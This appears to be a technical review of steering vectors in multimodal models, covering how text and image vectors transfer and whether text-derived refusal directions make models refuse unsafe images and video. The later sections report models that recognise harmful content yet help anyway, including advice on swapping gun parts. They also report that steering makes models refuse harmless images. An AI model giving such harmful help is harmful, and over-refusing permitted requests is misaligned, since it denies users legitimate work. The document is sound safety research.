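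### What an early-layer vector contains

In the running sum, v_0 depends entirely on which inputs researchers contrast and which position they read.

| What researchers read | Difference before the first layer |
|---|---|
| The last token, identical in both inputs | Zero |
| The last token, a different fixed word in each input | The same difference between two words, for every pair |
| The average over a text | Differences in vocabulary |
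| The average over the visual tokens | Differences in image content |

The first row covers most refusal directions and many other vectors, because chat prompts end in the same formatting tokens. A request for bomb-making instructions and one for a bread recipe both end in, say, a newline, which enters the model as the same vector. The difference is exactly zero, and its cosine with anything is undefined. (Some older models, including GPT-2, add a vector for the token's position to the input, so requests of different lengths also differ slightly.)

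In the first layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into the last token. Those earlier tokens still represent little more than separate words, so the difference between a pair's last-token activations mostly reflects wording, which varies from pair to pair. A concept that depends on how the words combine can appear only after further layers have processed them.

In early layers, the noise is large relative to the concept's contribution, though both may be small in absolute terms. Suppose that after the first layer, the concept adds a difference of length 0.1 and the wording adds noise of length 2 in each pair. By the noise formula, the expected cosine between two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. If the concept's contribution has grown to 1 by layer 15 and the noise to 5, the expected cosine is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

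Gangloff's measurements follow this pattern. He scored how well each concept's vector separated its own texts from all the others (0.5 is chance). These are the results for a text-only model with 28 layers:

| Activation used | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Average over the text | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

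At the input, the last token carries no information about the concept, but the average over the same texts is already informative, so early layers are not noisy for every kind of vector. However, the average's high score mostly reflects vocabulary, since a method based only on word counts scored 0.98 on these texts, higher than any layer of the model.

When the inputs end in different fixed words, the early vector is instead perfectly consistent across pairs but contains nothing about the behaviour. For example, if A is always the positive answer in contrastive activation addition, every pair has the same difference before the first layer, so the cosine between any two differences is exactly 1. This fits Panickssery and colleagues' finding that activations in Llama 2 separated by letter well before they separated by behaviour.

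The same caution applies to the vectors that Parekh and colleagues computed at layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5. Before the first layer, all vectors from the same pair of completions would have been identical, or zero if both completions ended in the same token. By layer 15, the image and question could already influence the vectors.

Word identity dominates for more layers in some models than in others. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared steering vectors with every word vector in the input table of two text-only models and recorded the highest cosine. It was high in the early layers of the Llama model but not in those of the Qwen model. This maximum should be compared with the maximum for a random direction, which would be about 0.07 with 128,000 word vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

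In a multimodal model, the same runs can give an informative early vector at some tokens and an empty one at others. Suppose a researcher shows LLaVA-1.5 photographs of dogs and cats, each followed by the same question. The visual tokens have already passed through the vision encoder, so their average differs between dogs and cats before the language model's first layer. The last token of the question is the same in every run, so the difference between dogs and cats at that token starts at zero and grows only as attention brings in information from the image.

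### Evidence from split halves and permuted labels

A split-half cosine can detect noise in an early layer, but it can't detect when a vector only reflects word identity. If every pair differs by the same two letters, any two halves of the data give the same vector, so the split-half cosine is 1.

When the letters are balanced, the split-half cosine before the first layer can be −1 even if nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose A is the positive answer in 50 pairs and B in the other 50, so the differences cancel over the full set. A random half might contain 27 pairs where A is positive and 23 where B is, which leaves a small vector pointing towards A. The other half then contains 23 and 27, which leaves a vector of the same size pointing the opposite way, towards B.

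Permuting the labels helps identify the unbalanced case. When all the differences are identical, the permuted vector lies on the same line as the original, so their cosine is 1 or −1 (unless the differences cancel completely). The quantity A that Luo and colleagues recommend reporting then reaches its maximum of 1. When A and the split-half cosine are both close to 1 in an early layer, this suggests that the vector represents a fixed difference in wording.

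The available tests don't measure how noise changes from the first layer onwards. Henry's split-half figures come from the layers where separation peaks, and Gangloff's 0.70 comes from the middle of the network. Kocielnik and colleagues instead used permutations to test whether directions that change behaviour form a separate group from directions that change self-reports. They obtained p = 0.049 in all four models, but with only 21 possible label assignments, p could not have been much lower. They also started at too deep a layer to test early noise.

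In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from a very early layer behaves as the explanation predicts. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* also compares vectors built from different datasets for the professor cue. The vectors from two datasets and from the pooled data had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, but the vector from another dataset, taken from layer 3, aligned with none of them.

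Distance between layers is probably not the only reason, since the three cue vectors had similar directions despite coming from distant layers. The researchers chose each layer with a linear probe, so a very early choice may be a sign that the dataset contained little usable signal at any depth.

Noise also depends on the concept and on how the model encodes images. In the three unified models that Zeng and colleagues studied, the image vectors for emotions and spatial relations in Emu3.5 and Liquid had split-half cosines between 0.45 and 0.84. All other vectors had split-half cosines of at least 0.91. Emu3.5 and Liquid use pixel-based image codes, which may contain less direct information about emotions and spatial relations than UniAR's codes do, so their layers would have to compute more of it.

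## Do text and images give the same vector for one concept?

The text and image vectors for a concept sometimes point in clearly similar directions but are more often nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects on a model's output, so cosine similarity is only part of the answer. Zeng and colleagues ran the most complete test, using unified models that generate both images and text. There is less evidence from models that accept images but produce only text, and two studies of such models disagree.

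### Building the two vectors

Zeng and colleagues chose eight concepts, each with two poles: emotion (sad or happy), age (young or old), cleanness (clean or dirty), chaos (peaceful or chaotic), size (small or large), depth (far or near), position (left or right) and colour (blue or red). For each concept they made 100 text pairs and 100 image pairs.

The text pairs fill a template, such as "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy", and the team took the activation at the last word. For the image pairs, one model generated a neutral picture, and an editing model, instructed to change nothing else, edited it towards each pole. The team inspected all the pairs and redid the failed edits (fewer than 5%). They averaged each image's activations over all its visual tokens. For both text and images, the steering vector at each layer is the difference between the mean activations for the two poles, scaled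 to a length of 1.

Every text pair for a concept ends in the same two words, one per text, so part of the text vector is the difference between those words, especially in early layers. The image vector averages over the whole picture, so it includes any side effects of the editing. These differences could lower the cosine between the two vectors even if the model represented the concept identically in text and images.

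The team added each vector to all the generated tokens, at the layers the vector came from. These layers were in a range around a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model. Each range covered four layers in UniAR and Liquid and eight in Emu3.5, which has about twice as many layers.

### Steering with the other modality's vector

For each concept, the models responded to 20 neutral prompts at ten steering strengths, five towards each pole. A judge model compared each steered output with the unsteered one, without being told which was which, and chose the one that showed more of a named pole. Ties counted as failures. The judge agreed fairly well with human raters (Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A vector's effect is the judge's success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over the strengths.

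Transfer is then measured against the native vector, which comes from the same modality as the output:

recovery = effect of the transferred vector / effect of the native vector

A recovery of 1 means that the transferred vector steers as well as the native one. The table gives averages over the concepts.

| Model | Layers | Text vector steering images | Image vector steering text |
|---|---|---|---|
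| UniAR | Early | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| UniAR | Middle | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| UniAR | Late | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | Early | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Emu3.5 | Middle | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Emu3.5 | Late | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Liquid | Early | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| Liquid | Middle | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Liquid | Late | 1.24 | 0.91 |

In UniAR, vectors from either modality kept most of their effect when applied to the other. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors steered text well only in the late layers.

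The results also depended on the concept. Averaged over models and layers, emotion had a recovery of 0.95 in both directions. Size transferred from text to images (1.12) but poorly from images to text (0.32). Left-right position barely transferred in either direction (0.08 and 0.01).

Native vectors for position also mostly failed, with moderate success only for images in UniAR, so the failure of transferred position vectors is weak evidence about transfer. Averaging over the visual tokens may be part of the cause, because moving a subject from the left of a picture to the right changes which tokens represent it but may barely change the average.

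Some vectors transferred even though their concept belongs mainly to one modality. In UniAR, a vector from pairs of sharp and pixelated images shortened a description of a day in the city from 65 words to 36 and introduced words such as "blurry". With other vectors of the same norm, including random ones, the descriptions were 57 to 73 words long. A vector for English versus French sentences gave houses in images mansard roofs and filled signs with invented French-looking words. A vector for camera height steered images cleanly but hardly affected text. When the model completed "The shot was taken from", this vector raised the probability of "below" from 3.7% to 12.8% but did not change the most likely next word.

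Zeng and colleagues contrast their results with those of an earlier study by Wang and Li, which found transfer only from text to images. That study mainly tested BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating text and images, and it built both kinds of vector from text inputs. Kang (2026) trained unified models instead of steering them and found a similar dependence on architecture. A skill learned in image understanding carried over to image generation, or the reverse, when the model had a fully shared transformer and a unified visual encoder, but loosely coupled models showed little or no transfer.

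### Why a recovery above 1 can mislead

Recovery is a ratio, so it can be high just because the native vector is weak. If the native vector has an effect of 0.25 and the transferred vector 0.30, recovery is 1.2, even though neither vector steers well. Zeng and colleagues leave out cases where the native effect is below 0.2, but this example would still be included.

This probably explains the high recoveries for images in Emu3.5 and Liquid. In the middle layers, the native image vectors had an average effect of only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. So UniAR's recovery of 0.84 represents stronger steering than Emu3.5's recovery of 1.23.

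A vector can have an effect near 0.5 without controlling the concept. If any large disturbance made a picture look chaotic, the judge would agree with the steering whenever it was towards chaos and disagree whenever it was towards peace, which would give an effect of 0.5. Recovery can't be used to detect this, because it compares the transferred vector with the native one, not with a random one.

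The team also scored the images with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. They edited each unsteered image towards both poles and measured which edit the steered image resembled more. In UniAR, the steered images moved towards the intended pole for every concept except position and, when the vector came from text, size. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the images moved only slightly. In Liquid, the scores for size and depth did not change with steering strength, although the recovery for size was 1.34 in the middle layers. DreamSim compares whole pictures and may miss small changes, but these results are still a reason to doubt the recoveries above 1.

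The vectors were also tested over different ranges of strength, each up to the point where outputs broke down. When steering images, transferred vectors could be used at higher strengths than image vectors. In Emu3.5, the maximum was 1.5 for image vectors and 5 for text vectors. Recovery therefore compares what each vector can achieve within its own range, not their effects at equal strength.

### How similar the vectors are

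The table gives the cosines between the text and image vectors in the middle layers. The random baseline is between 0.014 and 0.018 in these models.

| Concept | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Age | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Depth | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Size | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
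| Position | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

UniAR's text and image vectors clearly align for five of the eight concepts, while those of the other two models clearly align only for colour. Even at UniAR's cosine similarity of 0.60, only 36% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Noise in the image vectors does not explain the low cosines for emotion in Emu3.5 and Liquid. The lowest split-half cosine for these models' noisy image vectors is 0.45, and the lowest possible value for their text vectors is 0.91. The Spearman–Brown formula converts these to reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.95, so two vectors with the same true direction would have an expected cosine of about 0.77. Dividing Emu3.5's observed cosine of 0.09 by 0.77 to correct for noise raises it only to 0.12.

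Some vectors transferred well despite a cosine near zero. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image vectors for depth had a cosine of 0.03, yet recovery was 0.85 for images and 0.96 for text. A larger steering strength can't make up for so small an overlap, because even at its maximum strength of 15, the text vector moves an activation by only 15 × 0.03 ≈ 0.5 along the image vector, compared with 10 for the image vector at its own maximum. The text vector must therefore work mainly through directions that the image vector lacks. For emotion, the same calculation gives 15 × 0.47 ≈ 7, so a shared direction could account for much of the transfer.

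If the two vectors were noisy estimates of one shared direction, averaging them should cancel some of the noise and improve steering. Zeng and colleagues tried this when steering text in the middle layers, using six concepts:

| Vector | Effect on text |
|---|---|
| Text vector | 0.56 |
| Image vector | 0.47 |
| Three quarters text, one quarter image | 0.58 |
| Half text, half image | 0.55 |
| Half text, half random direction | 0.50 |

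The averages did not outperform the text vector alone by more than the judge's margin of error. The last row also shows that the effect depends little on the exact direction. An equal mix of the text vector and a random direction kept about 90% of the effect, even though its cosine with the text vector is only 0.71.

### The modality gap

The text and image vectors for emotion can have a cosine of 0.47 despite the modality gap, the separation between text and image activations. Each vector is the difference between "happy" and "sad" activations within one modality, so the two vectors can align even if text and images occupy distant regions, as long as "happy" and "sad" are arranged in the same way in both. The vectors would also be similar if happy images and happy sentences had similar activations, and so did sad images and sad sentences.

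Distances in UniAR's middle layers support the second explanation. The average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. For the other concepts, the ratio ranged from 7 to 40. Emu3.5 and Liquid showed the same separation.

The team also reports negative cosines between happy images and happy sentences after centring. Centring on the midpoint of two averages always makes them point in opposite directions, so this is weaker evidence than the ratio of distances, which does not depend on centring.

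Two invented examples show why similar activations and similar steering vectors are different things. Each activation has three numbers.

| | Distant regions, same direction | Same region, different directions |
|---|---|---|
| Happy image | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 1, 0) |
| Sad image | (10, −1, 0) | (10, −1, 0) |
| Happy sentence | (0, 1, 10) | (10, 0, 1) |
| Sad sentence | (0, −1, 10) | (10, 0, −1) |
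| Cosine between happy image and happy sentence | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Cosine between image vector and text vector | 1 | 0 |

In the left column, subtracting the sad activation from the happy one removes the large numbers that separate the modalities, so both vectors are (0, 2, 0). In the right column, the activations look almost identical because they share a large number, but subtraction removes it too, leaving (0, 2, 0) for images and (0, 0, 2) for text. So text and images can share a steering vector despite a modality gap, and closing the gap would not guarantee that they do.

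### Does the cosine predict transfer?

Across all three models, the rank correlation between the cosine and recovery (averaged over both directions of transfer) was 0.38. Position is left out because it could not be steered in most settings. The separate results vary widely, and they change when the cosine is compared with the transferred vector's own effect instead of with recovery:

| Model | Transfer | Correlation with recovery | Correlation with transferred effect |
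|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Text to images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR | Images to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | Text to images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5 | Images to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid | Text to images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid | Images to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Zeng and colleagues note that each model's correlation with recovery is strongest for the output its native vectors steer best, where the recovery ratio is most reliable. This may explain why the negative correlations turn positive in the last column, but it does not explain why the correlation for images to text in Emu3.5 falls from 0.47 to 0.04. In that case, the cosine seems to reflect how weak the native vector is rather than how well the transferred one works. Only the result for text to images in UniAR is strong by both measures.

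Even that result is based on few independent cases. Its 21 points come from seven concepts, each at three ranges of layers, and the three points for one concept are probably similar. With only seven independent points, a rank correlation of 0.76 would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance.

### Models that produce only text

Text vectors can change how a model such as LLaVA interprets an image only if they work on the visual tokens or on the text that draws on them. Rajaram and colleagues found that text vectors did not work on LLaVA-Next's visual tokens. For pairs of ImageNet categories, they tried both the difference between the two names' vectors in the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn activations into words, and the difference between the names' activations at the layer to be steered.

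Neither kind of vector moved the model's descriptions towards the new category better than random vectors did. Vectors from images worked much better and were most effective in the earlier layers. This fits the team's finding that deleting the visual tokens' activations after layer 12 had little effect on the coherence of descriptions.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took their vectors from the text-only models on which PaliGemma2 and Idefics3 are based, so the vectors had to still work after the later training on images. They used about 20 sentences for each concept, according to a forum post of the same title. In "The cat is on the table", for example, "on" expresses a spatial relation. The steering vector is the average activation at words that express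 the concept minus the average at the other words in the same sentences.

The team tested the vectors on questions about spatial relations from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual tasks. They chose the layer and steering strength using separate questions. The table gives accuracy on 150 test questions.

| Model | No steering | Text tokens steered | Visual tokens steered | Both steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
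| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

The choice of which tokens to steer explains much of the disagreement with Rajaram and colleagues. Steering the question's text tokens raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.3 percentage points. Steering only the visual tokens, as in LLaVA-Next, changed accuracy by −0.7 to 3.3 points, at most five answers out of 150. On counting questions, steering the visual tokens helped slightly more than steering the text tokens, but the largest gain was four answers.

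The same vectors raised accuracy more on five other datasets, by 7.6 points on average. Idefics3 improved from 59.8% to 94.0% on counting simple objects in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, which is too large a gain to be explained by chance. But the team used a few dozen questions from each dataset to choose whether to steer text tokens, visual tokens or both, so these results don't isolate the effect of steering visual tokens. The gains also varied between similar datasets. PaliGemma2-3B improved by 12.7 points on one set of photographs testing spatial relations but lost 0.3 points on another.

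Gan and colleagues did steer visual tokens in one demonstration. They showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red", taken from a text-only model's sparse autoencoder, to the visual tokens at layer 20. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The intermediate orange suggests that the vector combined with the colour in the image rather than just making the word "red" more likely. But text and image vectors were most similar for colour in all three unified models, so colour may be an unusually favourable case.

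The kind of concept probably matters too. Changing a description from one ImageNet category to another requires a vector that distinguishes, say, a lion from a backpack. The vector for spatial relations separates words about space from other words, rather than left from right, and may help the model use spatial information it already has. Its success is therefore consistent with the failure of the left-right vectors in unified models. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found, by steering, that models encode different kinds of visual concept in distinct ways.

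The two evaluations also have different standards for success. In LLaVA-Next, steering had to move the description towards a particular object, and the text vectors had to outperform random ones. Accuracy on a benchmark can rise if steering only changes some close decisions from wrong to right. Gan and colleagues compared their vectors with prompts, which raised accuracy by an average of only 1.0 point on the five other datasets. They did not compare them with random vectors. In PaliGemma2-3B, a vector for attributes such as colour also improved answers about spatial relations, so part of the gain may not be specific to the concept.

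In PaliGemma2, visual tokens can attend to the question, so a vector added to the text can affect the visual tokens at later layers. This isn't possible in LLaVA-Next or Idefics3, where tokens can't attend to later ones. But Idefics3 also gained most from steering text tokens on spatial questions, so this difference can't be the main explanation.

### Where text and image representations align

Studies of activations disagree about where in the model text and images begin to align, partly because they use different tests. Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at five layers of LLaVA-Next and asked people to interpret a sample of the features. The share of features that responded to the same concept in text and images increased with depth. However, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that alignment begins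 at the start of the language model.

Their method turns a word into a picture:

1. Take the activation of a word, such as "Jupiter", at a chosen layer of the vision-language model Gemma 3 4B, and subtract the average for 100 other words.
2. Start from a grey image and average its visual tokens' activations at the same layer, after subtracting those of plain grey. The average gives more weight to tokens that resemble the word.
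3. Adjust the pixels to increase the cosine between the image's average and the word's vector. Random shifts and noise discourage meaningless patterns that would exploit quirks of this one model.
4. Show the result to a different model, GPT-5, and ask what it depicts.

With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons at layer 1. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. The hint matters most for seasons, since a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The method failed for famous people and nationalities at every layer. A failure might mean only that the method did not find a suitable image, so the results are a lower bound on alignment.

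Some of the images contained the written word instead of a picture of the concept. Results from these images show that the model connects a word with its printed form, which is relevant to requests hidden in images, but not that it connects the word with the object's appearance.

Recognition collapsed at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma's 34 and only partly recovered later. In a separate test with photographs, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" in these middle layers were more similar to white noise than to either fruit. Wybitul and colleagues found no such collapse in InternVL 3 8B when they tested it on animals. Alignment therefore does not always increase with depth, and one model's pattern may not apply to another.

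The result for layer 1 is compatible with the finding by Krojer and colleagues that visual tokens in early layers most resemble text activations from layers 8 to 16. A visual token at layer 1 can resemble the right word's layer 1 activation more than those of other words, and resemble that word's layer 8 activation even more.

If so, researchers who want to steer visual tokens in an early layer might do better with a text vector from a middle layer. None of the three groups tested this combination. Zeng and colleagues and Gan and colleagues always added a vector at the layer it came from, and Rajaram and colleagues took theirs from either the same layer or the table of output words.

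In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues described another weakness of searching for the nearest activation: in three models, a few text activations were the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. Rescaling each activation dimension by its own mean and spread removed the problem, and the share of visual tokens with a fitting description then stayed between about 50% and 80% at all layers. A difference in means cancels a constant offset but does not rescale the dimensions, so a few dimensions with a large spread could still dominate the cosine similarity between steering vectors.

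A third kind of test works even if text and images don't share directions. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) compared vision models and language models that had never been trained together. The study used linear regression to predict one model's activations for a picture from the other model's activations for its caption, and the reverse. Prediction was poor in the earliest layers and best in the middle to late ones. Removing objects from the pictures made prediction worse, but removing the colour did not.

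Regression can learn any rotation between the two sets of activations, so its predictions would be perfect even if that rotation put every text vector at 90 degrees to its image counterpart. The cosine between each pair would then be 0, and adding the text vector to the visual tokens might do nothing useful. The late alignment that He and colleagues found is therefore evidence that text and images organise concepts in similar ways, but not that a text vector will steer an image representation without a learned conversion.

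## Does a refusal direction taken from text work on images and video?

A refusal direction computed from text alone can make multimodal models refuse far more unsafe images and videos. However, image activations often project onto that direction whether or not the image is harmful, so steering can also make a model refuse safe images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) showed both effects in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* and proposed a correction, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). MARS increased refusals of unsafe images in all five models in their main tests, but somewhat impaired harmless use.

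### Recognising harm without refusing

Multimodal models refuse harmful text much more reliably than harmful images. Xiao, Cui and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text, but to only 53.3% when it was in the image (*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), nine of ten models refused fewer than 26% of benign queries paired with a harmful image.

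Qwen3-VL-8B often detects the dangerous object in an image and still fails to refuse. Xiao and colleagues examined 200 of its unsafe replies. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky part but did not treat it as a safety risk. In one case, it identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping the gun's parts.

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in six models that accept video. The models labelled harmful videos with 81% to 96% accuracy, but gave harmful help in 48% of cases when such a video came with a benign question. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the average projection of activations onto a refusal direction was −8 for benign text, 11 for a harmful video with a benign question, and 42 for harmful text. The harmful video moved the activation only 38% of the way from benign to harmful text. The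 comparison included no harmless videos, so part of that movement may come from the presence of a video rather than its content.

In *Compositional Unalignment*, an audit of vision-language safety, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) found that models can almost perfectly represent harm that arises only from combining an image with text (scoring up to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance) without that representation controlling whether they refuse.

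Some older models represent harm poorly when a request includes an image. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests with about 90% accuracy for text, but only about 65% when the requests included images. Strengthening refusal only for harmful images requires activations that distinguish them from harmless ones.

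### The separation score

D'Incà and colleagues computed a refusal direction at each layer in the usual way, from the last tokens of 100 harmful and 100 harmless text instructions, leaving out any harmful ones that the model answered and any harmless ones that it refused. Their first steering rule multiplies the refusal direction by the activation's own projection onto it:

h′ = h + α(h · d)d

Here d is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. With α = 1, the rule doubles the activation's component along d. This moves activations with a positive component towards refusal and those with a negative component towards acceptance, so the rule works well only if harmful inputs have positive components and harmless ones have negative components.

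Three models were asked to caption safe and unsafe images from the ViSU dataset. At most layers, steering with the refusal direction taken from text made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones, so the direction carries over to images. But at layer 10 of Gemma 3, the steered model refused 96.4% of the safe images.

To find out why, the team defined a separation score for each layer:

Sep = average cos(h, d) over unsafe images − average cos(h, d) over safe images

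A high score means that unsafe images align with the refusal direction more than safe images do. The scores were close to zero in all three models. In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both had high cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which suggests that something common to all images dominates the activation.

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, let d be (1, 0) and let the component common to all images be (10, 0):

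| | Unsafe image | Cosine with d | Safe image | Cosine with d | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (11, 2) | 0.98 | (9, 2) | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| After subtracting (10, 0) | (1, 2) | 0.45 | (−1, 2) | −0.45 | 0.89 |

Centring raises the score because the large shared component no longer dominates the cosine. It adds no information about harm, since the two projections differ by 2 both before and after. The safe image now projects negatively, so the sign of the projection separates the two images, which is more useful for steering than the higher score.

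D'Incà and colleagues calculated the neutral mean by averaging the activations for 128 images of random colours. Subtracting this mean raised the separation scores in all three models. The number of images matters little. Steered Molmo2 refused 63.7% of unsafe images when the mean came from eight images, compared with 68.1% when it came from all 128.

### When and how far MARS steers

MARS works at a single layer, which the team chose without using any unsafe images:

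1. Subtract the neutral mean from the activation to get the centred activation h_c.
2. Project h_c onto d. If the result is zero or negative, leave the activation alone.
3. If the result is positive, measure the distance from h_c to two text centroids, which are the average activations for answered and for refused instructions. Call the smaller distance r.
4. Add a vector of length r in the direction d.

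The team treats r as the radius of a region that the text examples cover, and limits the step to that radius to avoid pushing the activation somewhere unfamiliar. They write the last three steps as

s = max(0, h_c · d)d,  α = r/‖s‖,  h′ = h + αs

The length of s cancels, so αs is rd. The projection determines whether an input is steered, but doesn't directly affect how far it moves. Suppose the centroids in the example are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The unsafe image at (1, 2) is 2.2 from the nearer centroid, so it moves by 2.2. A borderline image at (0.1, 2) is 2.8 away, so it moves further, although it shows less sign of harm. This may be one reason MARS still refuses some safe images.

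MARS applies the change to the prompt tokens and the first token of the reply, because the opening of a reply largely determines whether the rest is a refusal.

### Results on images

The table shows the percentage of ViSU images that each model refused to caption.

| Model | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, MARS | Unsafe, MARS without centring | Safe, no steering | Safe, MARS | Safe, MARS without centring |
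|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 97.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 66.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

Centring is essential in Molmo2, which otherwise refuses almost everything, and nearly as important in InternVL 3.5. In the two Qwen models, however, centring narrows the gap between refusals of unsafe and safe images, from 83 points to 76 in Qwen3-VL and from 61 to 51 in Qwen3.5. With centring, these models refuse fewer safe images, but their refusals of unsafe images fall by even more.

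Checking the sign of the projection has a smaller effect. Removing this check barely changed refusal rates but lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU test of knowledge and reasoning with images.

MARS also increased refusals on HADES, a dataset of harmful images with harmful words embedded in them, when the team paired the images with a neutral question. Refusals rose from 62.0% to 98.3% in Qwen3-VL and from 17.9% to 59.2% in Gemma 3. In InternVL 3.5, they rose from 16.7% to 88.3%, but the safety classifier Llama Guard rated only 79.8% of its replies as safe. At least 8.5% of the replies must therefore have counted as refusals despite being rated unsafe. The team detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a reply can contain such a phrase and still go on to help.

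A different weakness of the captioning test is that it counts every refusal to describe an unsafe image as a success, even though some users, such as content moderators, may have good reason to ask for a description.

MARS amplifies a model's existing tendency to refuse harmful text, so the model must have some to begin with. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, so its refusal direction came from those 33. Even so, MARS increased its refusal rate by 28.1 percentage points on ViSU and 32.1 on HADES.

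### Results on video

Video-SafetyBench pairs unsafe videos with benign-sounding prompts. The table gives refusal rates and, for comparison, includes results for SASA, which trains a classifier on multimodal safety data.

| Model | No steering | MARS | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 28.8% | 69.2% | 88.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.8% | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 26.2% | 78.2% | 88.6% |

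The increase from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL is striking because MARS uses no video data. But the benchmark contains no safe videos, so we can't tell from these figures whether the steered model would refuse those too. In the ablation on Molmo2 images, one method refused 97.1% of unsafe images by refusing nearly all images.

MARS can work much less well on video than on images. It made InternVL 3.5 refuse 70.4% of unsafe images but only 11.9% of unsafe videos. This may be because the neutral mean, which comes from still images, does not match the component that InternVL's video activations share, but D'Incà and colleagues did not test this explanation.

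### The cost to harmless use

With MARS, InternVL 3.5 refused 10.3% of safe ViSU images and Molmo2 refused 7.3%, compared with at most 0.5% without steering. Refusing one in ten harmless requests would be a serious fault in a general-purpose assistant.

Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe images, but its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. The other four models stayed within 0.1 points of their original MMMU accuracy. MARS does not change inputs with a negative projection, so many exam questions must have a positive one in Qwen3.5. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro was almost as low without centring (25.8%), so centring is not the main cause. A low refusal rate when captioning ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that steering is harmless on other tasks.

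Xiao and colleagues tried to reduce over-refusal by training the direction. They started with the average activation for harmful text that the model refused and subtracted the average for risky image-text requests that it answered. At many layers, adding this vector also made the model more likely to refuse benign requests. They chose a layer where it affected risky requests much more than benign ones, then adjusted the vector to preserve its effect on risky requests and reduce its effect on benign ones.

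In Qwen3-VL-8B, this method lowered the share of unsafe replies from 46.7% to 19.8% on SIUO, a set of images and texts that are harmless separately but risky together. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the gain did not come only from extra refusals. Accuracy on the general benchmark MM-Vet did not fall, but the team had used its questions as the benign training examples. The score on a separate test of general ability fell from 95.1 to 94.0, which is better evidence that the method did little damage to general ability. Unlike MARS, this method needs risky multimodal examples.

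### Does an image always push a model towards refusal?

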